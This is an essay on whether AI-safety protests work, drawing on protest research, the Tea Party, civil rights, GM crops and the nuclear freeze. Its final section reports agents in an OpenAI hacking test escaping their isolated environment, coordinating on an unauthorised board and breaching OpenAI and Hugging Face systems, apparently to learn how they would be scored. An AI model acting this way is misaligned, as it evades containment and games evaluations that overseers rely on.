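Many message tests measure only what people say they would do, as with the index of willingness to act in Social Change Lab's British trial. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had raised people's intention to do something and then checked whether they did it. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

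That half makes a considerable difference for something as rare as marching. Suppose people's readiness to march follows a bell curve and only the top 1% currently go. A campaign that shifted behaviour by the full 0.66 standard deviations would raise that share to 4.8%, while a shift of 0.36 would raise it to only about 2.5%. Many of the 47 experiments also concerned health habits, such as exercise, which people can take up alone and on any day, whereas a march happens once, on a set date.

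Oegema and Klandermans later followed people who said they would sign a Dutch petition against the cruise missiles. Within a few months, 18% had changed their minds. Of those who hadn't, 15% still didn't sign. So only about 70 of every 100 people who had said they would sign did, even though signing takes just a minute. Weak commitment to the campaign was one cause of both losses, and people's social circles were the other. People tended to change their minds when those around them didn't support the campaign, and to fail to sign when they had no contact with anyone who had signed.

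### One person more or less

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 in which each person joins once enough others have. Among 100 people in a square, for example, one might be willing to protest alone, another only after seeing one protester, a third only after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person starts, the second joins, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

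Now suppose the person who needed to see one protester needs to see two instead. The first person starts and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Persuading that one person to join after seeing a single protester would turn a protest of one into a protest of a hundred. Organisers of small marches can therefore take some comfort from the model, but they can't use it to tell how many more people they need before a march will grow.

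It also seems to contradict the climate strike experiment, in which people became less likely to go when they expected more strangers to. The difference may lie in whose participation people were considering. The Germans were guessing about other survey respondents in their city, whom they would never meet. In the review *Complex Contagions* (2017), the people who matter are friends and peers. Because joining a movement is demanding and can attract disapproval, a person usually needs encouragement from several peers who are already involved. The review describes a simulation in which loose ties between distant groups slowed a movement down by exposing newcomers to people who disapproved. A simulation can only show that this could happen, but the result is consistent with the Dutch petition. It suggests that organisers would do better to win over several members of one group, such as a choir,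 than one member from each of several groups.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, rejects the forum essay's advice to inform the public first and protest later. She agrees that reaching the public is the best hope, but thinks crowds that seem spontaneous nearly always depend on years of organising.

San Francisco offers mixed evidence on this. PauseAI's protests there had stayed at 25 to 40 people for some time, while the group added other locations. A much bigger march then took place under different organisers, who may have learned from PauseAI's experience. Most of the marchers had not been to PauseAI's earlier protests, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the march's speakers. In London, protests grew from a few dozen people to 300 largely under the same organiser, but with a new partner.

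### Did anyone ask them?

Most sympathisers may stay away from AI marches because nobody asked them to come, or because they knew about the march and saw no point in it. Organisers would respond to the first problem by inviting more people and to the second by inviting them to something different.

The best comparison comes from people who lived near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979. Local residents formed a group to keep the plant shut. Among neighbours who agreed with its goals, 13% took part in its activities. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland asked the other 87% why they hadn't, and *Micromobilization* lists the answers. Sorted by Klandermans and Oegema's stages, they look like this:

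| Where people stopped | Reasons they gave | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | disagreed with the group's tactics (6%), thought the problem not serious (4%) | 10% |
| Recruitment | had not heard of the group (26%), never invited (8%) | 34% |
| Motivation | opposed to joining any group (9%), felt powerless (5%), thought others could do it (5%), found the issue too technical (2%) | 21% |
| Barriers | family and personal matters (18%), money (7%), social pressure (2%) | 27% |
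| Other | | 8% |

Only 5% gave the free rider's reason. Some of those who cited family commitments may have been free riders too, since family is a more respectable excuse. But a quarter said they had never heard of the group, even though they lived close to a nuclear accident and shared the group's aims, and people have little reason to lie about this. The share who have never heard of PauseAI is surely much higher among people who worry about AI, most of whom live nowhere near an active chapter.

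Organisers' reports mostly support this explanation. Miller's remark that turnout depends on the work put in would make little sense if everyone who might come already knew about the march. The speaker in San Francisco noticed that, despite the flyers and promotion, virtually everybody there knew someone else attending, and compared it to getting people to see your band at the local bar. PauseAI advises its organisers to hand out flyers near the site exactly a week before a protest, because the same people may pass by again. Flyers do tell strangers about a march, but they seem to work much less well than an invitation from a friend.

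Research on other movements has found much the same. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes how protest spreads through networks of people who know each other, and draws attention to the participants who ask others to join. Every marcher could recruit someone, but at the Dutch rate of one in fifteen, a marcher would have to ask about fifteen sympathetic friends to bring one more person next time. Few people have fifteen friends who worry about AI and haven't been asked by somebody else.

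Some evidence also supports the other explanation. A PauseAI volunteer who had handed out flyers predicted that anyone who tried it would meet little disagreement about AI itself, and that the strongest resistance would come from people who think social change is impossible. Fewer people turned out in San Francisco in November than in July, even though the incidents with rogue AI agents had been in the news for months by then. This counts against the idea that people only need to hear about a march. However, the two turnouts aren't directly comparable, because rallies in other cities may have divided the crowd and the November demand for a treaty was narrower.

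To find out why people who agree don't join a protest, researchers need to follow those who stayed at home, which they seldom do. Interviewing marchers isn't enough, since they have all heard about the march and decided to come. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, notes that questioning the same people before and after a protest is difficult. PauseAI UK could run a simpler test with its own mailing list. Before the next march, volunteers would phone a randomly chosen half of the list and offer to meet them at the station. They would then compare how many people from each half turned up.

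My reading of the Dutch and Pennsylvanian figures together would be too strong if it treated either country as a model for AI.

The Dutch peace movement was already large and had reached most of its sympathisers, but it lost most of them afterwards. The group at Three Mile Island was small and new, and lost more people because they had never heard of it or were never invited. The AI movement is much more like the Three Mile Island group. More invitations should therefore bring more marchers for now, but if the movement grows, it will increasingly need to convince people that marching is worthwhile.

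### Marching with people who want something else

A small group can reach many people quickly by allying with organisations that already have members. Sociologists call this bloc recruitment. The standard example is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955. Local clergy led it, and their churches supplied the meetings, the money and the people. Churchgoers didn't have to seek out a group of strangers, and they could see that their friends were taking part.

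The London march in February was a modest attempt at something similar. Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in late 2025. The group focuses on harms AI is already causing and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating demonstrations against data centres that weekend, also supported the march. PauseAI UK says PauseAI and Pull the Plug supplied equal numbers of marchers, so the partnership may have doubled the crowd, although some people came for both.

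The partnership also gave people reasons to march other than the risk of extinction. Transformer reported that some marchers were angry about stolen artwork, water use and the power of technology companies. Several hadn't followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the invitation had reached well beyond people who keep up with AI policy. Rote Fahne News counted six groups in the coalition at a July demonstration in San Francisco, including PauseAI, QuitGPT and Stop AI, and reported that many demonstrators were worried about jobs after recent layoffs at technology companies.

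Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the London crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". People can march together behind that demand, but a government could still satisfy some of them with a citizens' assembly, for instance, without agreeing to a pause. PauseAI UK relies partly on its name to keep its main demand from getting lost. It can also use the hours after a march, as it did in London, where marchers talked in small groups about what worried them.

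## Do protests change opinion, votes or laws?

In July 2026 protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that autumn the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Rogue AI agents had been in the news all summer. That news worried the executives and may also have brought people out to march, so the timing alone doesn't show that the march worked.

Most research on protest has trouble isolating its effects because people tend to march where opinion is already moving their way. A town with a large march may therefore vote differently afterwards even if the march achieved nothing. Suppose support for a cause rises by 5 points in towns that had a march and by 2 points elsewhere. The marches may have caused the extra 3 points, or organisers may have picked the towns where support was growing fastest. Choosing at random which towns hold a protest would distinguish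 between these explanations, but movements rarely let researchers do this.

### Rain on Tax Day

Rain can affect protest attendance much as a lottery would, because it keeps people at home for reasons unconnected with politics. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending, held its first large national event on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Somewhere between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties, and it rained on some of the rallies.

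Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with drier ones, allowing for each county's usual chance of rain in April, its population and its past voting. Rain cut attendance by about half. It had no detectable connection with how the same counties had voted in 2008, which is what one would expect if the weather was as good as random. These were the differences afterwards:

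| Outcome | Where it stayed dry in April 2009 |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | 13% more |
| Turnout at the following year's rallies | about double |
| People strongly supporting the Tea Party, October 2010 | 6 points higher |
| Republican share of the vote for the House of Representatives, 2010 | 1.6 points higher |
| Votes by sitting House members, 2010 | about one more conservative vote out of 24 |

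The researchers also estimated how many votes each extra protester produced. Dry weather added 0.082% of a county's population to the rally, and a year and a half later it added 1.04% of the population to the Republican vote. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

extra votes per extra protester = 1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 13

The published estimate is 12.6 per protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. It is correct only if the number of people present explains the whole difference. But rain may also have made the rallies shorter and gloomier, and local newspapers ran 20–25% less coverage of the movement that week where it rained. The total effect of a dry day is therefore more reliable than the figure per protester. Still, a single day's weather seems to have changed how members of Congress voted, and few studies of protest come as close to an experiment.

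Most of the effect probably came from what people did after the rallies. Many local Tea Party groups began when organisers who hadn't known each other met at a rally. The estimates imply that every 100 extra protesters in 2009 led to about 9 extra local organisers the next year. At that rate, a march of 300 would produce about 28 organisers, more than the 20 or so people who regularly work behind the scenes for PauseAI UK. The Tea Party was growing very fast during a financial crisis, so an AI safety march may not recruit organisers at the same rate. Still, the findings suggest that the hours after a march, when strangers can exchange phone numbers and agree to meet again, may matter more than the march itself.

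### Votes in the 1960s

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972 and separated nonviolent protests from those in which the protesters started violence. He counted a county as exposed if a protest of at least ten people took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. He compared exposed counties with similar unexposed ones, and each county with itself over time. Near nonviolent protests, the vote for the Democrats, the party more favourable to civil rights, rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Near violent protests, it fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points in counties where nearly everyone was white.

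The evidence on violence is better, because Wasow could use rain there too. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all of them within a week. Rain in that week made them less likely. By the rainfall method, the violence lost the Democrats 5.6 to 7.9 points in November in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later that April, when there was little protest to prevent, had no such link to the vote. But simpler comparisons of the same counties put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Even a loss of about 2 points could have mattered. When Wasow simulated the election without the violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time.

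No rainfall test supports the gain from nonviolent protest. Sympathy for civil rights may have been growing faster near where people marched, for reasons the comparison did not account for.

Hardly any voters saw these protests in person, so most of the effect must have come through newspapers and television. Civil rights groups in the South often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to the television stations in Montgomery. In December 1962 about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, and by the middle of 1963, 48% did. The issue then faded from the answers almost as quickly as it had appeared, but Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. A movement may need only a short period of high public concern if a bill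 is ready. When Americans were asked the same kind of open question in 2026, AI and other technology stayed below 0.5% in most months.

Violence doesn't always reduce support for a movement. Wasow cites research by the political scientist Ryan Enos and colleagues, who found that violent protest in Los Angeles shifted votes on some education measures in a liberal direction. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against drawing direct lessons from the 1960s, when racial tension was near its highest of the century and the riots did far more damage than recent unrest.

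### Scaling down to a few hundred people

In counties that held a Tea Party rally, an average of 0.24% of the population attended. The same share of London's roughly 9 million people would be about 22,000, but 300 marched there in February 2026. San Francisco's march in July drew 350 people, a larger share of the city's population at about 0.04%, but still roughly a sixth of the Tea Party average. Nobody knows whether each protester has the same effect when turnout is this low. If newspapers and legislators ignore crowds below some minimum size, a march of 300 could have no effect even if a march of 3,000 would have a large one.

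The Tea Party also held more than 500 rallies on the same day, and angry participants could vote Republican the following year. At 12.6 votes per marcher, San Francisco's 350 marchers would produce about 4,400 votes, but it isn't clear who would receive them, because the largest group of Americans trusts neither party on AI. An AI march would have to achieve more through other means, such as letters to legislators or new volunteers.

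Wasow used a minimum of ten participants only to decide which protests to count. This cut-off doesn't show that small protests work, because many of the protests he counted were enormous. They also belonged to a campaign that the press followed for years, and reports were especially sympathetic when police or white mobs attacked peaceful marchers. Nobody attacked the marchers in London, where diners in a burger restaurant briefly stopped eating to stare, according to Transformer.

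### What a politician learns from a crowd

Protest could also affect policy without changing any voter's mind, by giving politicians new information. People can answer a poll without caring much about the subject, but marching takes more of their time. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out what a rational leader should conclude from the size of a protest. Some people hold extreme views and would march whatever the circumstances to push policy their way, so the leader learns nothing from their turnout. The informative marchers are moderates, who come only if something has persuaded them that the matter is serious. The leader therefore subtracts the extremists and changes policy if the remaining number is large enough.

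In a simplified version, let T be the turnout, E the number of committed activists the leader expects in any case, and K the number of moderates needed to change the leader's mind. Policy changes if

T − E > K

Suppose a minister expects 250 committed people at any protest about AI and would reconsider the government's policy if 5,000 others joined them. A march of 300 has only 50 more people than expected, far below the threshold, while a march of 6,000 has 5,750 more, enough for the minister to reconsider. But if a large trade union that has always brought 7,000 members to its marches brings only 6,000, the same minister learns that the union is losing strength.

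How the minister interprets a march of 300 people therefore depends on the turnout they expected. A minister who remembered the few dozen protesters of the previous summer would notice the growth. One who knew that PauseAI UK could rely on about 100 people, and that a second group supplied half the marchers, would discount most of the crowd. One who expected thousands, having read that most people think AI is moving too fast, would conclude that the worry was shallow, and the march would harm the campaign. Organisers who tell the press that turnout doubles every seven months also raise expectations, and then need more than 700 people in November to meet them.

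The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 were a huge surprise. East Germans had held no mass demonstrations since the authorities violently suppressed a revolt in 1953. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts how the people of Leipzig then demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row, with more than 300,000 turning out on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Marching was dangerous and the authorities were used to empty streets, so each larger crowd revealed how many ordinary people had turned against the state. A march in London reveals less, because officials there see marches all the time and joining one carries little risk.

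The Tea Party results are hard to explain with this theory. A legislator can see that it rained, and should conclude that a small rally in the rain is weak evidence of local opinion. Busy legislators may not make that correction, but they had a year and a half of polls and other evidence to correct their first impression, and Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the rallies' effect on their votes was fading. That fits better if the rallies changed local politics than if they only revealed it.

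Researchers can test directly how politicians respond to protests. In *Demonstrating Power*, researchers showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited to vary features of the event. Researchers could similarly show Members of Parliament a report on an AI march, giving the turnout as 300 to half of them and 3,000 to the other half, and then ask how much attention they would give the subject.

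### The 3.5% rule

Activists often take a numerical target from the work of Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. According to the "3.5% rule", no government has withstood a movement in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. The climate group Extinction Rebellion adopted the target, and some AI activists now cite it too. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, or 8,000 times the crowd in London.

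The rule comes from a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to a guide to the rule from Commons Library, an online collection for activists, all of them aimed to overthrow a government or gain independence for a territory. A campaign counted as successful if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Participation meant the number of people seen at the largest single event, such as a mass demonstration.

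Chenoweth (2024) cautions in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the rule describes past movements and doesn't guarantee that future ones will win. A nonviolent movement in Bahrain failed after 2011 although more than 6% of the population had joined it at its peak. Reaching 3.5% isn't necessary either, since most successful nonviolent movements never did. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as size, and often precede it. Movements with broad support may tend both to win and to draw big crowds, in which case a big crowd without that support would not be enough to win. The movements in the database also weren't aiming for 3.5%, because nobody had yet heard of the rule.

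Chenoweth has also said that the rule may not apply to movements for reform, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't apply to a pause. Mass protest can bring down a dictator when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop obeying orders, and the campaign then has what it wanted. A movement for a pause wants the government to stay in place, write a complicated law, enforce it against rich companies and persuade China to do the same. The New World similarly objects to the climate movement's use of the rule, because nearly all the campaigns the rule is based on tried to topple autocratic governments, which is a much simpler aim than achieving a complex policy.

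A protest about weapons policy in a democracy has passed the threshold before. In 1983, about 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the Dutch population, demonstrated in The Hague against cruise missiles. Two years later the Dutch government agreed to accept the missiles anyway, but they never arrived because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished them. The protests may have helped to delay the decision until the treaty made it irrelevant, but they failed by the database's one-year standard.

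### Blockades, arrests and hunger strikes

A group too small to hold a large march can still get attention by blocking a building's entrance. Members of Stop AI, which wants to permanently end the development of superintelligence, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London.

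Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how the public reacts to such methods in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, people read about movements that used milder or more extreme actions. The researchers defined extreme actions as those that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when it used extreme actions, whether it was campaigning for animal rights, against abortion or against Donald Trump. They also supported its cause less. They thought the actions immoral, felt less connection with the activists and so identified less with the movement. Even people who would normally sympathise reacted this way, according to *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study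 finds* (2020).

Extreme protest tactics pose a dilemma because they attract attention and put pressure on institutions, even if they reduce public support. Activists may also misjudge how the public will react. In an earlier version of the research, committed activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected them to win people over.

In his critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Social Change Lab founder James Ozden objects that everyone in the experiments read about a protest of some kind. Outside the laboratory, a blockade gets far more coverage than a quiet march, and Ozden argues that the larger audience can make up for a weaker effect on each person. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, a gain of 200 supporters, while a blockade reaches 500,000. If the blockade wins over a net 0.5%, it gains 2,500 supporters and Ozden is right. If it puts off a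 net 0.5%, it loses 2,500, and more coverage makes the loss bigger. An experiment that compares an extreme protest with a moderate one can't tell these cases apart, because that requires comparing people who hear about the blockade with people who hear about no protest at all.

Ozden's argument is most plausible for a little-known cause. Most people have never heard of Stop AI, so the group has little goodwill to lose. But a report of an arrest may be the first thing people learn about anyone who wants to stop AI.

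Judging by the experiments, the public would react differently to Stop AI's two methods. Blocking an office door is disruptive, but it inconveniences employees of a company many people distrust, so it should offend the public less than blocking a highway. A hunger strike harms only the striker and disrupts very little, so it may not count as extreme by the researchers' definition, though observers could still find it alarming or manipulative. By Lohmann's reasoning, a politician learns little from either method. Someone who gives up food for weeks or accepts arrest is clearly very committed, but a leader already assumes that a cause has a few such people and wants to know about the moderates. Neither hunger strike made the company stop building more powerful models.

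Extreme tactics may still help other groups in the same movement. Researchers call the more disruptive or demanding part of a movement its radical flank. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also learned of a group with radical tactics. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, although its description was the same. Radical demands without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderate group.

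The two sets of findings are compatible. Disruption lowers support for the group that does it and can raise support for another group in the same movement that doesn't. For AI, the obvious beneficiary would be PauseAI, which organises only legal protests. But it would benefit only if the public knew that the groups were different, as participants in the experiments did. Stop AI and PauseAI have similar names and overlapping demands, and both belonged to the coalition behind a demonstration in San Francisco in July 2026. A viewer who briefly sees arrests on the news may conclude that people who want to pause AI break the law, and support for PauseAI would then fall too. The tactics in the experiments also included property destruction and violence, which contrast with legal protest much more sharply than sitting in a doorway does.

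PauseAI can try to reduce the confusion by saying at every protest that its members act within the law. Researchers could test this message cheaply with a survey experiment. They could show people a news report about a Stop AI blockade, tell a randomly chosen half that PauseAI holds only legal protests, and ask everyone what they think of PauseAI.

### What the AI marches have done so far

Press coverage is the easiest effect to observe. Even a Turkish newspaper and a Greek news site reported on the marches of November 2026, which is a lot of publicity for such small crowds. In 2009 newspapers gave the Tea Party more space where its rallies were larger, so AI protesters may be getting attention now because they are new. If so, later marches will have to be bigger to get the same coverage. Most people who see the coverage weren't at the march, and the persuasion experiments give little reason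 to expect that one short news item will change their minds much.

The marches in San Francisco and London have also brought in new people. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Transformer that even London's February crowd would look "tiny compared to what comes next". The Tea Party results make this growth worth tracking, but turnout doesn't show how many newcomers stayed. An organiser could find out by taking names at the march and checking six months later how many of those people had volunteered, written to a legislator or brought a friend.

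It is much harder to attribute a company's behaviour to a protest. Employees at OpenAI and DeepMind can hear protesters outside, and some may already share their worries, but companies also respond to incidents, regulators, investors and each other. A protest with a specific demand would provide better evidence than one calling for a general slowdown, if the company met the demand soon afterwards and rivals facing the same news did not.

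Polling a city before and after a march is a poor way to measure its effect on opinion. If 64% of residents think AI is moving too fast, each poll needs about 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point change, and 300 marchers are unlikely to shift opinion across a whole city by that much. Any shift might also be due to that week's news rather than the march.

Organisers could learn more by randomising the timing of rallies themselves. The next time Stop the AI Race plans rallies in about 20 cities, it could list 40 suitable ones, pick 20 at random for the first round and hold rallies in the other 20 three months later. Before the second round, it would compare the numbers of new volunteers, local news stories and letters to members of Congress in the two groups. With only 40 cities, the comparison could detect a large difference but not a small one.

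## How far did earlier campaigns against a technology depend on events?

Small protests have preceded a large change in policy at least once. In the late 1990s, European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, stripped at the World Food Summit and blocked ships. They don't seem to have held a march of tens of thousands, yet by mid-1999 the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze filled Central Park in 1982 but never won the law it wanted.

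Both campaigns coincided with alarming events. Europe had a major food scare months before the first GM soya arrived, and the nuclear freeze campaign grew under a president whose officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. PauseAI and MIRI both think a crisis could make a pause possible, so it matters how much events contributed to these earlier results.

### What an event can and can't do

Thomas Birkland studied how American politicians reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that greater harm to it is possible. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at about the same time. This helps campaigners because officials and companies can't agree on a reassuring account before the public hears the news.

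An event can make people see a problem without giving them a solution. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), written after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, John Kingdon described three streams in policymaking that mostly run separately. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to connect them, usually an advocate who has promoted the same proposal for years, and the window closes when people's attention shifts.

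The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 fits both accounts. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so draft laws already existed, and environmental groups were ready to press for them. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the tanker ran aground.

### GM crops in Europe

Activists, including the German Greens and Britain's Green Alliance, began questioning genetic engineering in the 1980s, when most Europeans barely knew what it was. Then several things happened within a year. In March 1996, after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Two weeks later the European Union approved imports of Monsanto's GM soya. The first shipments arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace activists tried to stop them. In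 February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly.

Press coverage of GM food grew rapidly and became more hostile after the BSE crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither had anything to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

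BSE, the usual explanation for this, probably did lasting damage to people's trust in food regulators, but it can't be the whole explanation. A month before the BSE announcement, two British supermarket chains had begun selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well until the autumn of 1998. If BSE alone had turned shoppers against GM food, they would have stopped buying the purée in 1996. Greece, where opposition rose most, had found no cases of BSE by 1999.

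In Britain, sales of GM tomato purée fell when campaigning and press coverage intensified. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets against GM food and pressed supermarkets to drop it. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, a claim the Royal Society later rejected because it found the experiments flawed. Monsanto spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign that year. Greenpeace then leaked a memo in which Monsanto's pollster reported that public support was collapsing.

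The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro argue in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) that supermarkets gave the campaigners their best means of influence. A few chains sold most of Britain's food and competed for trust through their own brands. GM soya offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, and a chain could replace it at modest cost. After the frozen-food chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, any rival that kept them had to explain why. The other big chains had dropped them too by the spring of 1999.

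Governments had begun to act before the shops did. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize against the wishes of most member governments. The rules allowed this if those governments couldn't agree. Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize at home. That April, 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food.

The moratorium itself came in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Member states had different numbers of votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. These five countries had

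10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30

The Commission could still have forced approvals through, as it had in 1997, but it didn't try. Its members had resigned that March after an inquiry into fraud and mismanagement, and Belgium was having another food scare, over dioxin in chicken. No law created the moratorium, so people call it "de facto". It lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn under the new rules.

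Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics had met by the time of the European campaign against GM food. Food scares had made regulation look like a problem, labelling was a ready proposal, and Green parties had joined several governments. Some steps of the mass route hardly mattered. Opposition grew without much public understanding, as surveys in those years found that only about a third of Europeans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Most scientists consider approved GM foods as safe as conventional ones, so the campaign may also have won on a false warning.

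The last step held only partly. By 2018, European farmers were growing GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But they still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

Opponents of AI lack most of these levers. Consumers can't easily boycott AI, because companies build it into many products and give much of it away. AI companies have also been willing to lose money for years. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022. Paying customers matter more to them now, so a boycott by large corporate clients might hurt. Some people already seem to be avoiding AI, though this is a much smaller step than a supermarket clearing its shelves. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of Americans who said they "never" used AI rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July.

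National bans on AI would also achieve less than Austria's ban on GM maize. Austria could keep the maize out of its fields, which was largely what Austrians wanted, but it couldn't protect them from a superintelligence trained in California. Even a ban on using AI is hard to enforce in one country. After Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400%. Local refusals of data centres are the closest equivalent to Austria's ban, but a company can build in another state instead.

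### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980 with a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher. She called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided each could verify what the other was doing. That November, voters in three districts in western Massachusetts backed the idea on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency.

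The campaign grew as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and the new administration frightened people, rather than in response to any single disaster. One Pentagon official told a reporter that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, if there were enough shovels.

On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people, or 0.3% to 0.4% of the American population, rallied in New York for a nuclear freeze. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine, with about 60% of the vote overall. In a May poll by CBS and the *New York Times*, about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one if it would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, or if either side could cheat without the other finding out. Opponents of an AI pause are likely to raise the same two objections about China.

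The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after supporters had accepted an amendment that would end the freeze if talks on reducing weapons failed. Three weeks later the House voted to pay for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate set the resolution aside that October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Walter Mondale ran for president in favour of a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan.

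The nuclear freeze campaign reached people, persuaded them, got them to take part and even put pressure on politicians, all to a degree that no AI campaign has approached, but it failed to turn that pressure into law. Voters did have some influence through Congress, which pays for missiles and could refuse to. Congress used this power a little in 1985, when it limited the MX to 50 missiles. It has no equivalent power over AI models that private investors pay for. In about half the states, however, campaigners can put a proposal on the ballot, as the freeze campaign did.

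Historians disagree about whether the movement had a less direct success. Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the 1987 treaty that abolished the cruise missiles Dutch protesters had opposed. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, told Wittner that officials took the freeze seriously because it threatened congressional support for new weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that this pressure helped bring Reagan into negotiations in 1982, well before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

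Paul Lettow, by contrast, documents that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, regardless of the protests. Beth Fischer attributes the change in Reagan's tone largely to events in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. Gorbachev made concessions that his predecessors would not have. Some conservatives add that the treaty was possible only because the United States had deployed new missiles in Europe, which a freeze would have prevented.

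The case that the campaign helped start talks is stronger than the case that it shaped their outcome. Reagan's officials had an obvious reason to look willing to negotiate in 1982, but by 1987 the campaign had faded, and the treaty went further than the campaign had asked.

### The summer of the rogue agents

The best candidate so far for a focusing event on AI happened between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. Yeni Şafak reports that the agents got past network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the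 attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them.

The attack only partly matches Birkland's description. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested worse to come. But it injured nobody, and the news came out in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and the detailed reports followed on 26 August. Most of the people in Engagious's August dial tests still hadn't heard about it.

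Measuring the break-in's effect on opinion requires polls that asked the same question before and after it. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The break-in presumably didn't reduce concern. The two pollsters surveyed different samples with differently worded questions, which can easily produce a gap of this size. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

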